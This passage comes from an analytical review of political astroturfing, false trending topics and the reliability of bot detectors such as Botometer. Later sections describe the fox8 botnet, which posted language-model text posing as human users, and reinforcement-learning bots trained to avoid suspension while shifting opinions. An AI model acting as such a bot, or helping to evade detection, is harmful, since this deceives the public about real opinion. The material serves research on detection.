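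The opposing argument is that Twitter presented trends as a measure of what the public was talking about, and a party that schedules its volunteers' posts distorts that measure even if every participant is sincere. Jakesch and colleagues add that such campaigns could drown out more substantive participation by citizens, but they leave open whether the result is publicity or propaganda.

Twitter's rules were unclear about posting to order, since they banned coordinating others for "artificial engagement or amplification" but allowed people to coordinate in support of a cause. In 2020 the company suspended accounts of people hired by Michael Bloomberg's presidential campaign to post its messages. It had also shut down an app through which volunteers of a conservative American group posted prepared texts. Modi's app worked in much the same way, yet by August 2020 Jakesch and colleagues had seen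 no significant action against participants in the Indian campaigns.

Four properties help distinguish the cases: whether the posters use their real identities, whether they take part willingly, whether readers can see who organised the posts, and how much of the posting a central organiser directs.

| Case | Identity | Consent | Disclosure | Central direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korean agents, 2012 | Invented | Employees under orders | None | Daily tasks |
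| BJP supporters, 2019 | Apparently real for most | Voluntary | None in the posts | Hashtag, time and text |
| Kenyan network, 2024–25 | Not known | Paid | None | Shared hashtags and messages |
| Cai Xukun's fans, 2018 | Real fans, many side accounts | Voluntary, at their own expense | Fan clubs often visible | Target post and shared tools |

**Identity** is the clearest of the four tests. Someone who posts under several invented names misstates how many people hold an opinion, whatever their reason. The agents fail this test, as would any IT cell employee with 50 accounts, but a volunteer with one account passes.

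People who post for a campaign without pay do not always fully consent to what they post. In February 2019 Pratik Sinha, who runs an Indian fact-checking site, got into one of the BJP's shared documents and reversed the meaning of some texts. A government minister then posted that "working for the middle class is low on the agenda" for Modi, as Quartz reported. He had evidently agreed to support the campaign without reading the text he posted. Pressure can also weaken consent. In September 2025 an aide to Shinjiro Koizumi, a candidate to lead Japan's ruling party, pressed campaign staff and supporters to praise him on the video site Niconico, according to a magazine report cited in The Star's *Streaming scandal hits frontrunner in Japan PM race* (2025).

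The email contained 24 sample comments, according to Asia Business Daily's *Koizumi's Campaign Accused of Directing 'Praise Comments'*. Koizumi apologised, mainly for the wording. The Japan Times' *Koizumi apologizes over campaign team requesting favorable online comments* (2025) reports that he and the politician whose office sent the email both regretted that some expressions went too far. Neither objected in principle to giving supporters a script.

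The Indian campaigns do worst on disclosure. Anyone could find the WhatsApp groups and the app, but users who saw #ModiMeinHaiDum on the trending list had no sign that a party had scheduled the posts and supplied sample text. In one alert, members were asked to "alter it a bit" rather than copy the samples exactly, which makes sense only if the posts were meant to look independent. Keller and colleagues consider astroturfing a form of disinformation, even when everything in the posts is true, because it creates this false impression of independent support.

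The Democratic National Committee (DNC), which runs the US Democratic Party, openly offers supporters ready-made content on a public page, *Spread the Word*. But in early 2025 it also relaunched its rapid-response work as @FactPostNews, an account designed to look like an independent news aggregator, according to a Semafor report quoted in Political Wire's *Inside the Dems’ Secret Strategy to Flood the Internet* (2026). A DNC official said that the people running some other accounts would not have realised they were spreading the party's messages. These people had real identities and shared the posts willingly.

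Unions, charities and parties all direct their supporters, so central direction alone does not make a campaign illegitimate. The direction can also be loose. Deepak Mhaske, who took over the BJP's national social media work in August 2026, organised volunteers through regional WhatsApp groups in 2018. He let them write their own messages as long as these matched the party's "thoughts and ambitions", according to *BJP promises ‘positive content’* (Mehrotra, 2026).

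Telling people when to post is harder to defend than giving them text to post. A supporter's opinion is the same at 9 a.m. as at noon, and followers can read it at either hour. Posting within the same few minutes mostly affects the trending algorithm, which ranks topics higher when posts rise suddenly. Demonstrations have starting times too, but a passer-by can see roughly how large the crowd is, while a place on the trending list doesn't show how many people took part. Even a count of 46,000 posts does not show how few people started them.

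The volunteers were therefore taking part in politics while the organisers used them to manipulate the trending list. Blaming each participant would be unfair, but their sincerity does not make the trend a fair measure of public interest. Openly naming the organiser would remove most of the deception, though the list would still overstate unprompted interest.

Organised fan groups also coordinate their posts, and their enthusiasm is not in doubt. Fans who take turns reposting a singer's message, each from one account, are doing much the same as the Indian volunteers who promoted the prime minister, and it would be inconsistent to condemn only the fans. Users of the Xingyuan app went further, controlling about 176 accounts each on average. Limiting each person to one account would have stopped most of their reposts, but not 416 real supporters posting the same hashtag at nine in the morning.

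## How many real users a false trend brings in

A topic usually trends because something has happened, and many people would have posted about it even without a trending list. Someone who posts #SuperBowl may be watching the game, copying a friend or responding to the list. If posts increase after a topic is listed, either the event or the list could be the cause.

False trends offer a way around this problem. Nothing in the news made Turkish users discuss a particular betting site on a particular night, so if real users' posts jumped when the site appeared on the trending list, the list was probably the cause. Schlessinger and colleagues used false trends as a natural experiment, a situation that researchers did not arrange but can use to separate cause from coincidence. They knew of no earlier study that had measured the effect of listing a topic.

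### The effect of being listed

The study covered 418 Turkish hashtags from July 2019, which sellers had pushed with posts they quickly deleted, and the 75 Indian hashtags that BJP supporters had promoted at agreed times. The Turkish set contained more than 3 million posts from 790,000 users, and the Indian set contained 2.36 million posts from 244,000 users.

They first removed the posts they knew to be false. They then used lists of who followed whom to divide the remaining posts into two groups. If an account that a user followed had already posted the hashtag, they assumed the user had learned of it there. If not, they assumed the user had seen it on the trending list. Finally, they counted posts in five-minute intervals and fitted this model:

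$$\log E(Y_{ht}) = \alpha + \lambda D_{ht} + \tau t + \gamma (D_{ht} \times t) + \beta E_{ht} + \xi_h$$

- $E(Y_{ht})$ is the expected number of posts with hashtag *h* in interval *t*.
- $D_{ht}$ is 1 while the hashtag is on the list and 0 otherwise, so $\lambda$ measures the jump at listing.
- $\tau$ is the growth that was already under way, and $\gamma$ is the change in that growth after listing.
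- $E_{ht}$ counts posts by users who had already been exposed through accounts they followed, and $\beta$ adjusts for them.
- $\xi_h$ allows each hashtag its own level of popularity, and $\alpha$ is the overall starting level.

Because the model works with logarithms, listing multiplies new posts by $e^{\lambda}$. The Turkish estimate of $\lambda$ is 0.823, which gives a multiplier of $e^{0.823} \approx 2.28$, an increase of 128%. The ranges below follow from the paper's standard errors.

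| Data | λ | Increase in new posts | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turkey | 0.823 | 128% | 72% to 201% |
| India, assuming the earliest possible listing time | 0.506 | 66% | 16% to 137% |
| India, leaving out the hour in which listing occurred | 0.524 | 69% | −8% to 211% |

Schlessinger and colleagues summarise this as an increase of 60% to 130% within five minutes. The Turkish result is solid, but the Indian one is much less certain because the researchers knew the listing time only to within half an hour or an hour (the paper gives both figures). The more cautious Indian estimate is compatible with no effect.

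The percentages also make the effect seem larger than it is, because few people were using the hashtags beforehand. The increase is about one extra post a minute. If a 128% increase adds five posts in five minutes, the starting level was about four posts in five minutes.

A typical attacked keyword stayed on Turkey's list for 105 minutes. Even if the extra post a minute had continued for all that time, the list would have directly brought in only about 105 posts, fewer than the several hundred false posts in a typical attack. It probably brought in fewer still, because the effect faded quickly. In both countries $\gamma$ cancelled out $\tau$, so posts jumped at listing and then stopped growing. The extra posts still come from real users, so they remain in a dataset even after a researcher deletes every false account.

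Reaching the top ten added about 4% to the effect of listing, but the margin of error is so wide that the true figure could be anywhere from a large loss to a large gain. The estimate comes from the 89 of the 418 Turkish hashtags that reached the top 50 and the top ten at different times.

An experiment gives better evidence that position matters. In *The Ranking Effect*, Chan, Saha and colleagues (2025) showed 585 American users of the discussion site Reddit screenshots of its popular feed, with the same ten posts in different orders, and asked them to pick one to three to read. Moving a post from the top to places six to ten reduced its odds of being picked by about 40%. Few participants said position had influenced them. Position did not change how relevant, trustworthy or well made they found a post, and neither did showing or hiding the counts of votes and comments. Because everyone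 had to pick at least one post, the experiment measured how a feed divides attention among posts but couldn't show whether it increases attention overall.

### How far to trust the estimate

Some errors make the effect of listing look too small. The model assumes that anyone who followed an account that had used the hashtag saw it there, although people miss most of what appears in their timelines. This assumption matters most in India. Once the BJP's main account used a hashtag, the model could no longer count any of that account's followers, who numbered 17.4 million by January 2022, as having found it on the list. Only 2.5% of users in the Indian data, about 6,100 people across 75 hashtags, had no earlier exposure. Another 16% had followed exactly one account that had used the hashtag, and some of them may have come from the list.

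Other errors work in the opposite direction. Twitter's timeline also recommended posts from accounts that a user did not follow, and the researchers could not see who had received them. They tested one part of this problem by comparing the positions of 148 trending hashtags in Twitter's ranked timeline and in a chronological one, and found no significant difference.

In India, the search for copied texts would also have missed original posts by members of the WhatsApp groups. The model would wrongly credit such a post to the trending list unless the member followed an account that had already used the hashtag. The same error would occur with Turkish clients who posted their own advertisements as soon as a keyword trended. Some of the "new" posts also came from people who attach popular hashtags to unrelated advertising. They were responding to the list, but their posts don't indicate interest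 in the topic.

Schlessinger and colleagues think that the errors mostly make their estimate too low, but that the true effect is still modest. Their view is reasonable for Turkey, where the deletions left little for followers to see and the listing times were accurate. For India, the errors could make the estimate too high or too low. The paper discloses that one of the researchers consulted for Twitter while the paper was under revision.

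The list did reach different people. In both countries, users who apparently came from it posted less often and followed fewer accounts than those who had learned of the hashtag through people they followed. In India, about 40% of their followers had not yet been exposed to the hashtag, compared with 20% for the other group. This difference follows partly from how the groups were defined, since someone whose contacts have not used a hashtag probably belongs to a circle where it is rare. But a party that wants to reach people outside its own supporters would care about those circles.

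None of these figures includes users who read a slogan on the trending list, search for it or like a post about it without writing anything. Only the platform has data on how many do. Seeing a trend also doesn't mean a user is persuaded by it. A study described in The Intercept's *Those Russian Twitter Bots Didn’t Do $#!% in 2016, Says New Study* (2023) found no evidence that Russian accounts meaningfully pushed American voters towards Donald Trump.

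### How many users coordinated accounts draw into reposting

After a topic reaches the trending list, it spreads further mainly when users repost one another. In *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2022), Cinelli, Cresci and colleagues examined how coordinated accounts contribute to this spread, using 11.3 million posts from the month before the December 2019 UK general election. They compared accounts by which posts each had reposted, giving more weight to obscure posts, and labelled the most similar accounts as coordinated. They then studied 49,331 posts by other authors that at least one coordinated account had reposted.

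Twitter's data included the original author of a repost but not the account the reposter got it from. The researchers assumed that each reposter got the post from whichever of the accounts they followed had shared it most recently. This let them map each post's reposts as a branching tree, called a cascade. Of the 205,277 accounts that reposted, 1,192 were coordinated.

| Average for each repost | Coordinated accounts | Other accounts |
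|---|---|---|
| Steps from the original post | 1.26 | 1.56 |
| Minutes after the original post | 259 | 354 |
| Further reposts drawn directly | 0.61 | 0.53 |

Coordinated accounts clearly reposted earlier and closer to the source, but it is doubtful that they drew in more people. The averages for the two groups differed by 0.08. These averages come from resampling the data 50,000 times, and one of them, 0.61, had a standard deviation of 0.12 across samples, which is larger than the difference between the groups. The paper reports the difference as statistically significant, but its test compared the thousands of resampled averages with each other, and with that many averages even a trivial difference will come out as significant.

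The cascades with a large share of coordinated accounts were mainly small. In one example, 16 of the 20 accounts were coordinated, and no ordinary user reposted from any of them. In another, 108 of the 911 accounts were coordinated, and 82% of the ordinary users were further down a branch from one of them. Cinelli and colleagues conclude that coordination helps to start a cascade but has little to do with its later growth. They caution that a large cascade with few coordinated accounts could be a very successful manipulation or a genuine movement.

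The paper's best-known result is a saturation point. As the coordinated share of a cascade rose, so did the share of links between coordinated and ordinary accounts, until both reached about 50%. Beyond that, extra coordinated accounts brought no further contact with ordinary users. Cinelli and colleagues infer that a small number of coordinated accounts is more efficient than a large one. But simple arithmetic predicts much of this. If a share *x* of accounts is coordinated and links form at random, the mixed share is

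$$2x(1-x)$$

which reaches its maximum of 50% when *x* is 50%. The result therefore says little about tactics.

Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior*, asked how well the coordinated accounts had done compared with the best they could have done. They counted the ordinary users who had reposted directly from a coordinated account. They then calculated the highest count that the same number of accounts could have achieved anywhere in the same cascade, and divided the first number by the second:

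$$\rho = \frac{\text{observed influence}}{\text{highest possible influence}}$$

Suppose three coordinated accounts drew two ordinary users directly, but the three best-placed accounts in the cascade drew six. Then $\rho$ is 2/6, or about 0.33. Checking every possible placement would take too long in a large cascade, so the researchers' algorithm starts from the ends of the branches and works back towards the original post. At each account, it stores the best result if that account is counted as coordinated and the best result if it is not.

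They applied this to 4,116 of the UK cascades, each with at least 15 accounts. Small cascades sometimes had high values, but in larger ones $\rho$ settled at around 0.1, or 10% of the maximum. The maximum is a demanding standard because the best positions usually belong to the accounts that end up attracting the most reposts, and no campaign can know in advance which those will be. Still, the result agrees with the earlier finding that coordinated accounts did little to enlarge the bigger cascades.

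Results differed for state-backed campaigns. Di Marco and colleagues also used repost networks around accounts that Twitter had removed for taking part in information operations. They simulated a message starting from all of a campaign's accounts at once. Each account that received it had a single 30% chance of passing it to each user who had reposted that account before. For comparison, they started the same message from an equal number of accounts in the network's most densely connected core.

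In most of the Iranian networks, and in those from Ecuador and Cuba, the campaign accounts reached more users than the core accounts did. They generally did worse in the networks from Russia, China and Thailand. The number of campaign accounts did not explain the difference. When the researchers extracted cascades from the same networks, most also had a high $\rho$, so the change of method does not explain the contrast with the UK.

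Di Marco and colleagues suggest that the UK activity may have been unusually ineffective, or that the detection method picked the wrong accounts. The second explanation should be taken seriously, because committed party supporters also repost in similar ways and the method can pick them out too. Twitter had attributed the other accounts to known operations. The high scores come from simulated messages and reconstructed cascades. The networks also contained only campaign accounts and users who had posted about the same subjects, which may have made the campaigns look more central than they were on Twitter as a whole. The scores show that some campaigns were well placed to spread a message, but they don't measure how many people the campaigns reached.

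### Whether journalists take up topics that bots push

A false trend can reach far more people if news outlets report it, as they did for many of the Indian campaigns. Researchers have compared the timing of bot posts and news stories to find out whether bots lead the news more generally. They mostly use Granger causality, a test of whether one series helps predict another after accounting for the second series' own past. Despite its name, the test does not prove causation, because bots and journalists may both be reacting to the same event, with the bots reacting faster.

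In *Algorithmic Agents in the Hybrid Media System* (2022), Duan, Li and colleagues compared 1.66 million posts about COVID-19 with 50,356 stories from six American outlets between March and May 2020. A classifier labelled 9% of the accounts as bots. The researchers sorted the text into 33 usable topics and tested whether bots' attention to a topic on one day predicted news coverage of it the next.

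Coverage in the liberal outlets MSNBC and HuffPost rose after bot activity on six topics, including the failings of Trump's response and the availability of tests. Coverage in the conservative outlets Fox News and Breitbart rose after bot activity on two, while *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post* rarely responded. With 33 tests for each group of outlets and the usual 5% threshold, one or two significant results would be expected by chance, so the conservative outlets' two are within that range and the liberal outlets' six are above it. One of the six topics was whether dogs were immune to the virus, which is hard to explain as a partisan choice.

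There was no topic on which ordinary users posted more after the bots had posted more, and on three topics they posted less. On ten topics, however, the bots posted more after ordinary users had.

*Social bots as agenda-builders* (Arceneaux, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) found even less influence on the press during the 2022 midterm elections in Ohio. The study analysed 935,021 posts from campaigns, 47 newspaper accounts, the public and 2,064 accounts that a classifier had labelled as bots. Of 17 issues, bots led the campaigns on four, the press on one and the public on one. Chance alone would produce about one in 17. The public led the bots on eight issues.

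The bots had a stronger effect on tone, mainly that of the campaigns, whose posts became more negative after the bots' posts did. Arceneaux told WYSU (2026) that this was the most significant finding. In a summary from the University of Florida College of Journalism and Communications, the researchers describe the bots' overall impact as "moderate". The larger effect on campaigns makes sense if their staff watch Twitter closely for attacks and reporters have other sources. But the newspapers' Twitter accounts are only a partial record of what the papers printed, so the study could have missed some influence on their coverage.

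*Social media bots influence political news coverage* (Singh, 2024), a preliminary draft, reports a larger effect. Twitter's changes to its programming interface from November 2022 disabled many bots, and Singh compared coverage of 382 members of Congress before and after. Politicians lost about 1.55 online articles a day if bots made up 20% of the accounts engaging with them, and 0.32 if bots made up 6%. The average was about five articles a day. The drop was roughly three times as large in lower-quality outlets, which fits the idea that these outlets rely more on online popularity.

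The timing makes this hard to interpret. The midterm elections were on 8 November 2022, and Singh found more bot activity around politicians in close races. Those politicians would normally get extra coverage during the campaign and lose it afterwards, whatever happened to the bots. The draft compares each politician with their own past coverage, but that does not correct for a decline that was steeper for candidates in close races.

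### Which false trends the public adopts

No study has directly compared false trends that spread with those that died, but post totals in the Turkish and Indian data were very uneven. Half of the Turkish hashtags had no more than 693 posts, while the average was about 7,200, so a small number of hashtags accounted for most of the activity. In India the median was 5,268 and the average about 31,500. Some of those posts may date from before or after the campaigns. Schlessinger and colleagues also found that the effect of being listed as trending varied widely, which they attribute to the content of the hashtags.

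The most likely explanation is that real users need a reason to post about a topic they see on the trending list. Almost nobody has a reason to post about an advertisement for a betting site, but a slogan about a prime minister three weeks before an election gives millions of people a reason to agree or object.

A topic also needs a network of users to spread it. Growth among users with no earlier exposure stopped soon after the hashtag was listed as trending, and most later posts came from people who had seen it through accounts they followed. The Indian campaigns had politicians with huge followings, as well as supporters who already followed each other. The Turkish sellers' accounts deleted their posts, so a follower who looked a few minutes later would have found nothing to repost. The two countries differed in too many other ways to determine how much each of these advantages contributed.

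The findings on bots and news support this, since bots followed the public's topics more often than they led them. A manipulator has the best chance with a subject that people already want to discuss, and many of the posts that follow would probably have appeared anyway.

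## Detecting individual false accounts

The studies of bots and news used software to decide which accounts were bots, as did Ng and Carley when they estimated the average share of bots at about 20%. Such figures depend on the accuracy of the detection software, which researchers have debated for years.

### How a supervised detector works

Researchers used Botometer, originally called BotOrNot, more than any other bot detector for Twitter. By 2022 it was answering about 250,000 queries a day, according to *Botometer 101* (Yang, Ferrara and Menczer, 2022), a guide by three of its developers. Botometer is a supervised classifier, which means that it learns from accounts somebody has already labelled as bots or humans. It works in five steps:

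1. The developers gather labelled accounts. Version 4 used 14 datasets with about 37,600 bots and 26,400 humans. People had labelled some of these accounts by hand. Other labels rested on assumptions, for example that celebrities are human and that followers bought from a vendor are bots.
2. Software turns each account into a list of more than 1,000 numbers, called features. They describe the profile (such as the account's age and whether it has a default picture), the timing of posts, the wording and mood of the text, and the account's friends and repost network. The repost ratio that Yu, Asur and Huberman calculated on Weibo is a feature of this kind.
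3. The developers train a random forest, a large set of decision trees that each vote "bot" or "human". Version 4 has a separate forest for each type of bot in the data and one for humans.
4. To check a new account, Botometer takes its 200 most recent posts and other users' posts that mention it, calculates the features and counts the votes. The result is a score between 0 and 1, which the website displays on a scale from 0 to 5.
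5. The user picks a threshold and treats every account above it as a bot.

Botometer gave an account both a score and a "complete automation probability", which is the estimated chance that the account is a bot. The probability also depends on an assumption about how common bots are. A score of 0.7 does not mean that the account has a 70% chance of being a bot.

On its own labelled data, version 4 gave a randomly chosen bot a higher score than a randomly chosen human 99% of the time. The developers warned that accuracy could fall for inactive accounts, for languages other than English and for kinds of bot missing from the training data. Nearly half of the bots in that data came from one collection of accounts that spread links to pornographic sites.

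Botometer also depended on free data from Twitter. In early 2023 the company announced that it would end free access to its programming interface on 9 February, as Popular Science reported in *Twitter’s latest bad idea will kill vital research and fun bot accounts*. That May, Shannon Jankowski of the writers' organisation PEN America argued that the new prices would hinder journalists who used Botometer and similar tools, according to the First Amendment Coalition.

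Botometer is now mainly an archive. It returns scores calculated from data collected before June 2023, according to a June 2024 notice with OSoMe's *botometer*, the software package from Indiana University's Observatory on Social Media. Accounts created after the cut-off therefore have no archived score, and an older account that has since been sold or hijacked keeps the score it had under its previous owner. Users can also calculate new scores if they supply the data themselves, according to Indiana University's catalogue entry *Botometer Pro Api*.

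### Why a good detector can flag more humans than bots

Suppose 5% of 10,000 accounts are bots, and a detector finds 80% of the bots (its recall) but wrongly flags 5% of the humans. It flags 400 of the 500 bots and 475 of the 9,500 humans. Only 400 of the 875 flagged accounts are bots, a precision of 46%.

In general, if *p* is the share of bots, *r* the recall and *f* the share of humans wrongly flagged, then

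$$\text{precision} = \frac{r\,p}{r\,p + f\,(1-p)}$$

The same detector performs very differently as bots become rarer:

| Share of bots among 10,000 accounts | Bots flagged | Humans flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,000 | 250 | 94% |
| 15% | 1,200 | 425 | 74% |
| 5% | 400 | 475 | 46% |
| 1% | 80 | 495 | 14% |

Labelled datasets often contain roughly equal numbers of bots and humans, so they fall near the top of the table, while a typical conversation on a microblog is probably nearer the bottom. To reach 90% precision when 5% of accounts are bots, this detector would have to wrongly flag no more than about 0.5% of humans. Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms, but the detector would miss more bots.

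### The dispute over false positives

Rauchfleisch and Kaiser (2020), in *The False positive problem of automatic bot detection in social science research*, tested Botometer version 3 by collecting daily scores for 4,134 accounts over three months in 2019. These accounts should have been easy to classify, because the humans included members of the US Congress and the German parliament, and most of the bots were openly identified as bots.

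Rauchfleisch and Kaiser resampled the accounts so that 15% were bots, an earlier estimate for Twitter as a whole, and applied a Botometer threshold of 0.76. Published studies had used thresholds as low as 0.43. Even at 0.76, 41% of the flagged accounts were human, and Botometer missed about 80% of the bots. These figures imply that it wrongly flagged only about 2.5% of the humans. If 5% of the accounts had been bots, about 70% of those flagged would have been human at the same error rates.

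Results were worse for German politicians. When Rauchfleisch and Kaiser combined the politicians' accounts with the self-declared bots, only 24% of the flagged accounts were bots. Scores also changed over the three months, and 27% of the main group of self-declared bots were above the threshold on some days and below it on others, so a study's classification of these accounts could have depended on the date.

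Botometer's developers replied that some of the German politicians might have automated part of their activity. Rauchfleisch and Kaiser then checked all 27 politicians' accounts that scored above 0.76 and found only one with any relevant automation, a link that copied Facebook posts to Twitter. Their check answers the developers' objection, but most of the other accounts had hardly posted, so many of the errors came from a type of account the developers had already described as difficult.

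Gallwitz and Kreil (2022), in *Investigating the Validity of Botometer-based Social Bot Studies*, judged Botometer much more harshly. It gave 47% of the members of Congress on Twitter a score above 0.5 in April 2018, but only 0.4% in May 2019. Gallwitz and Kreil suspect that the developers had added these accounts to the training data as examples of humans. If so, the later test measured little more than whether Botometer could recognise accounts from its training data. That would also help explain why Rauchfleisch and Kaiser, who collected their scores the same spring, got their best results with US politicians.

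*Demystifying Misconceptions in Social Bots Research* (Cresci, Yang and colleagues, 2023) is a reply to the critics by Yang and Menczer of Botometer, Cresci, who created several of the standard bot datasets, and other researchers. They object that public figures' accounts are a poor sample of Twitter's users because teams usually run them. That is a fair criticism of the Congress test, but Gallwitz and Kreil also examined ordinary accounts.

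Keller and Klinger used Botometer to estimate that 9.9% of the followers of German parties were social bots during the 2017 election campaign. Gallwitz and Kreil repeated the analysis in May 2019 with the same threshold, and Botometer flagged 51.8% of 521,991 followers. The true share is unlikely to have risen fivefold in 20 months. Gallwitz and Kreil sorted the flagged accounts by score, examined every 2,500th by hand, and found no social bots among these 109 accounts. If their judgements were right, the standard statistical upper limit on the share of social bots among all the flagged followers is about 3%.

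Cresci and colleagues reply that critics and developers were counting different things. Many detectors classify any partly automated account as a bot, including a news agency's account that posts headlines automatically. Gallwitz and Kreil were looking for automated accounts that pose as humans to manipulate opinion. This difference cannot explain most of the errors, because the great majority of the flagged accounts that Gallwitz and Kreil examined showed no sign of automation. The broader definition also makes a bot count less useful as evidence of manipulation.

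A better objection is that a well-made fake may look like an ordinary user even when someone examines the account by hand, so finding no social bots among hundreds of accounts does not prove that there were none. The inspection is much stronger evidence that Botometer had flagged many real people.

Gallwitz and Kreil also argue that counting bots with a threshold is circular, because the best threshold depends on how common bots are, which is what the researcher wants to find out. Among the German followers, lowering the threshold from 0.76 to 0.5 raised the supposed share of bots from 52% to 67%. A simple count of flagged accounts therefore cannot establish how common bots are, but a researcher who knows the detector's error rates for the accounts in question can correct the count.

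### Benchmarks that one question can solve

Detectors achieve near-perfect test results but make many mistakes in practice. In *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*, Hays, Schutzman and colleagues (2023) found one explanation in the datasets that researchers use to train and test detectors. They replaced the complex models with decision trees of at most four levels.

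On cresci-2017, one of the most popular datasets, a single yes-or-no test classified 98% of accounts correctly. One such test used the word "earthquake". The dataset's human accounts came from an earlier project on natural disasters, and all of them had used the word. A classifier can therefore get an excellent score on this dataset without learning anything about bots. On TwiBot-20, another dataset, checking only whether Twitter had verified the account gave 82% accuracy, five percentage points below the best published model. Verified accounts had been automatically labelled as human when that dataset was built.

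Hays and colleagues then trained random forests on all but one of the datasets and tested them on the one left out. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of bots and the share of humans classified correctly. Guessing would give 50%, and seven of the ten tests gave between 52% and 62%. The other three gave 77% to 84%, but on datasets that shared accounts or collection methods with others. A detector with 1,000 features might do better, since these forests seem to have used only a few basic counts, such as followers and posts, but the drop is still large enough to matter.

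In their reply, Cresci and colleagues call the comparison unfair because a simple rule fitted to one dataset will do well on it, while a general detector has to work on many. But Hays and colleagues used their rules to show that a high score on these datasets proves little, not as usable detectors. Cresci and colleagues do not refute that claim about the scores.

The reply is more persuasive on why the datasets are so narrow. One operator usually creates a whole network of bots, so those bots share peculiarities, and nobody can draw a random sample of bots that are trying to stay hidden. Cresci and colleagues add that developers had been reporting these limits since 2013. They also say that Hays and colleagues tested only supervised detectors, although other methods look for groups of similar accounts. In *Botometer 101*, the tool's developers had already accused some critics of using selected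 failures "in disingenuous ways" to dismiss the whole field.

Despite the tone of their dispute, Botometer's developers and critics agree on the main practical points. Cresci and colleagues write that bot detection is "nowhere near to being a solved problem", and they tell researchers to check a sample of a detector's results by hand. A study that reports only the number of accounts above a Botometer threshold fails to meet either side's standards.

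### How the fox8 botnet gave itself away

Language models removed one clue that detectors had relied on, which was repetitive or clumsy text. *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (Yang and Menczer, 2023) describes an early AI-powered botnet on Twitter. Companies train chatbots such as ChatGPT to refuse some requests, and at the time the refusals often contained the phrase "as an AI language model". Operators who posted the output without checking it sometimes published these refusals.

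Yang and Menczer searched posts from October 2022 to April 2023 for the phrase "as an AI language model" and found 9,112 accounts that had used it. In a sample of 100, about three-quarters appeared to be people sharing or discussing ChatGPT's answers. But some of the others kept linking to the same three websites, registered on 8 and 9 February 2023. Searching for those links led to 1,140 accounts, which Yang and Menczer named the fox8 botnet after one of the sites.

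The accounts mostly promoted cryptocurrency. They used stolen selfies, followed one another, and mixed original posts, replies and reposts fairly naturally. They averaged 74 followers, and most were more than seven years old, so a filter for new accounts would have missed them. Of the 1,205 posts in which they revealed themselves as bots, 81% were refusals to write harmful content. Harmless requests rarely produce a refusal, so this figure does not mean that most of the botnet's posts were harmful.

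Botometer identified almost none of the accounts as bots at a threshold of 2.5 out of 5. Its developers had trained the version tested before ChatGPT's release, and each account on its own looked much like a human's.

Yang and Menczer next tried software that estimates whether a language model wrote a text. GPTZero, a commercial detector, gave nearly all the posts a probability close to zero, including the obvious refusals. A classifier from OpenAI did better. The average score of an account's posts separated the botnet from an equal number of humans with an F1 of 0.84. F1 is a common summary of precision and recall:

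$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

It is high only when both are high. The 0.84 somewhat overstates performance, because Yang and Menczer chose the threshold that gave the best result on the same accounts they used to calculate it.

The method failed outside that dataset. It labelled 815 of 1,986 randomly chosen accounts (41%) as bots. Yang and Menczer examined the 250 with the highest scores and found only a few that looked suspicious. The method did particularly badly on very short texts, scoring both "thank you" and "amen" above 60 out of 100. Few Twitter accounts were using language models at the time, so even a much better text detector would have produced mostly false alarms.

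An operator could easily have avoided this mistake by filtering out the telltale phrase or using a model that does not refuse. Fox8 is therefore good evidence that such botnets existed by early 2023, but it probably represents only the carelessly run ones.

### Bots that learn to avoid detection

Results vary widely in later tests of detection on bots that use language models. A review by Xiong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity*, cites one experiment with detection accuracy above 98% and another in which up to 29.6% of the bots escaped detection. The results depend largely on whether the bots can adapt to the detector.

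La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues (2026), in *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots*, studied bots that adapt using reinforcement learning. They used data from an experiment on a purpose-built social network with 80 bots and 225 recruited people, only 86 of whom took an active part. Four software agents each controlled 20 bots and tried to make users more favourable to a topic, such as a wealth tax or the safety of genetically modified food.

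The agents used reinforcement learning, in which software tries different actions and increasingly chooses those that earn a reward. They gained points when a bot won a human follower or shifted a neighbour's opinion, and lost points when the network's detector suspended a bot. They could make a bot post, like, follow or stay quiet, or bring in reserve accounts. Over five days, the participants reported accounts they suspected, without learning whether they were right.

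| Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human reports, weighted by each person's accuracy | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.58 |
| BotBuster, trained only on older data | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Llama language model, trained further on this experiment | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
| Weighted average of several AI detectors, also trained further | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| The same approach with human reports added | 0.87 | 0.68 | 0.76 |

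The AI detectors did poorly without examples from the experiment. One labelled every account a bot and had a precision of 0.51, because about half of the scored accounts were bots. This high share of bots makes the precision figures look better than they would on a real platform. The mixed method in the last row wrongly flagged roughly 10% of the humans in a sample of 80 bots and about as many humans. If only 5% of accounts were bots, the same error rates would give a precision of about 25%.

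Adding human reports helped only a little. Both averaging methods found about 54 of the 80 bots, and the human reports reduced the number of wrongly flagged people from about 11 to 8. La Gatta and colleagues report a higher F1 of 0.80 for another mixed method, which combined the votes of many subgroups, but the precision and recall they give for it yield an F1 of only 0.74. Weighting the human reports also requires knowing how accurate each person is, so a platform would first have to check many of their reports.

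People and software found different bots, which is a reason to combine them. The main weakness of the human reports was coverage, since participants never reported 228 of the 305 accounts, including 38 of the bots. They also did not improve over the five days. Accounts reported by several people were more likely to be bots. Bots made up 47% of accounts with one report and 86% of those with four, although only seven accounts had exactly four.

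### Change in behaviour as a signal

In *Behavior Change as a Signal for Identifying Social Media Manipulation*, Ariyarathne, Ariyarathne and colleagues (2026) measured how much an account's behaviour changes over time, rather than looking for a particular kind of behaviour. They expected people to vary moderately, simple bots to repeat themselves, and repurposed accounts to change abruptly.

Their software writes an account's history as a string of symbols. In the string for actions, T is an original post, r a repost, p a reply and a dot a long pause, so "p.T.r" is a reply, a post and a repost with pauses between them. A second string records what each post contains, such as links, hashtags or images. The software cuts the strings into segments and compares them. One of its measures uses file compression:

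$$\text{distance} = \frac{\text{joined} - \text{smaller}}{\text{larger}}$$

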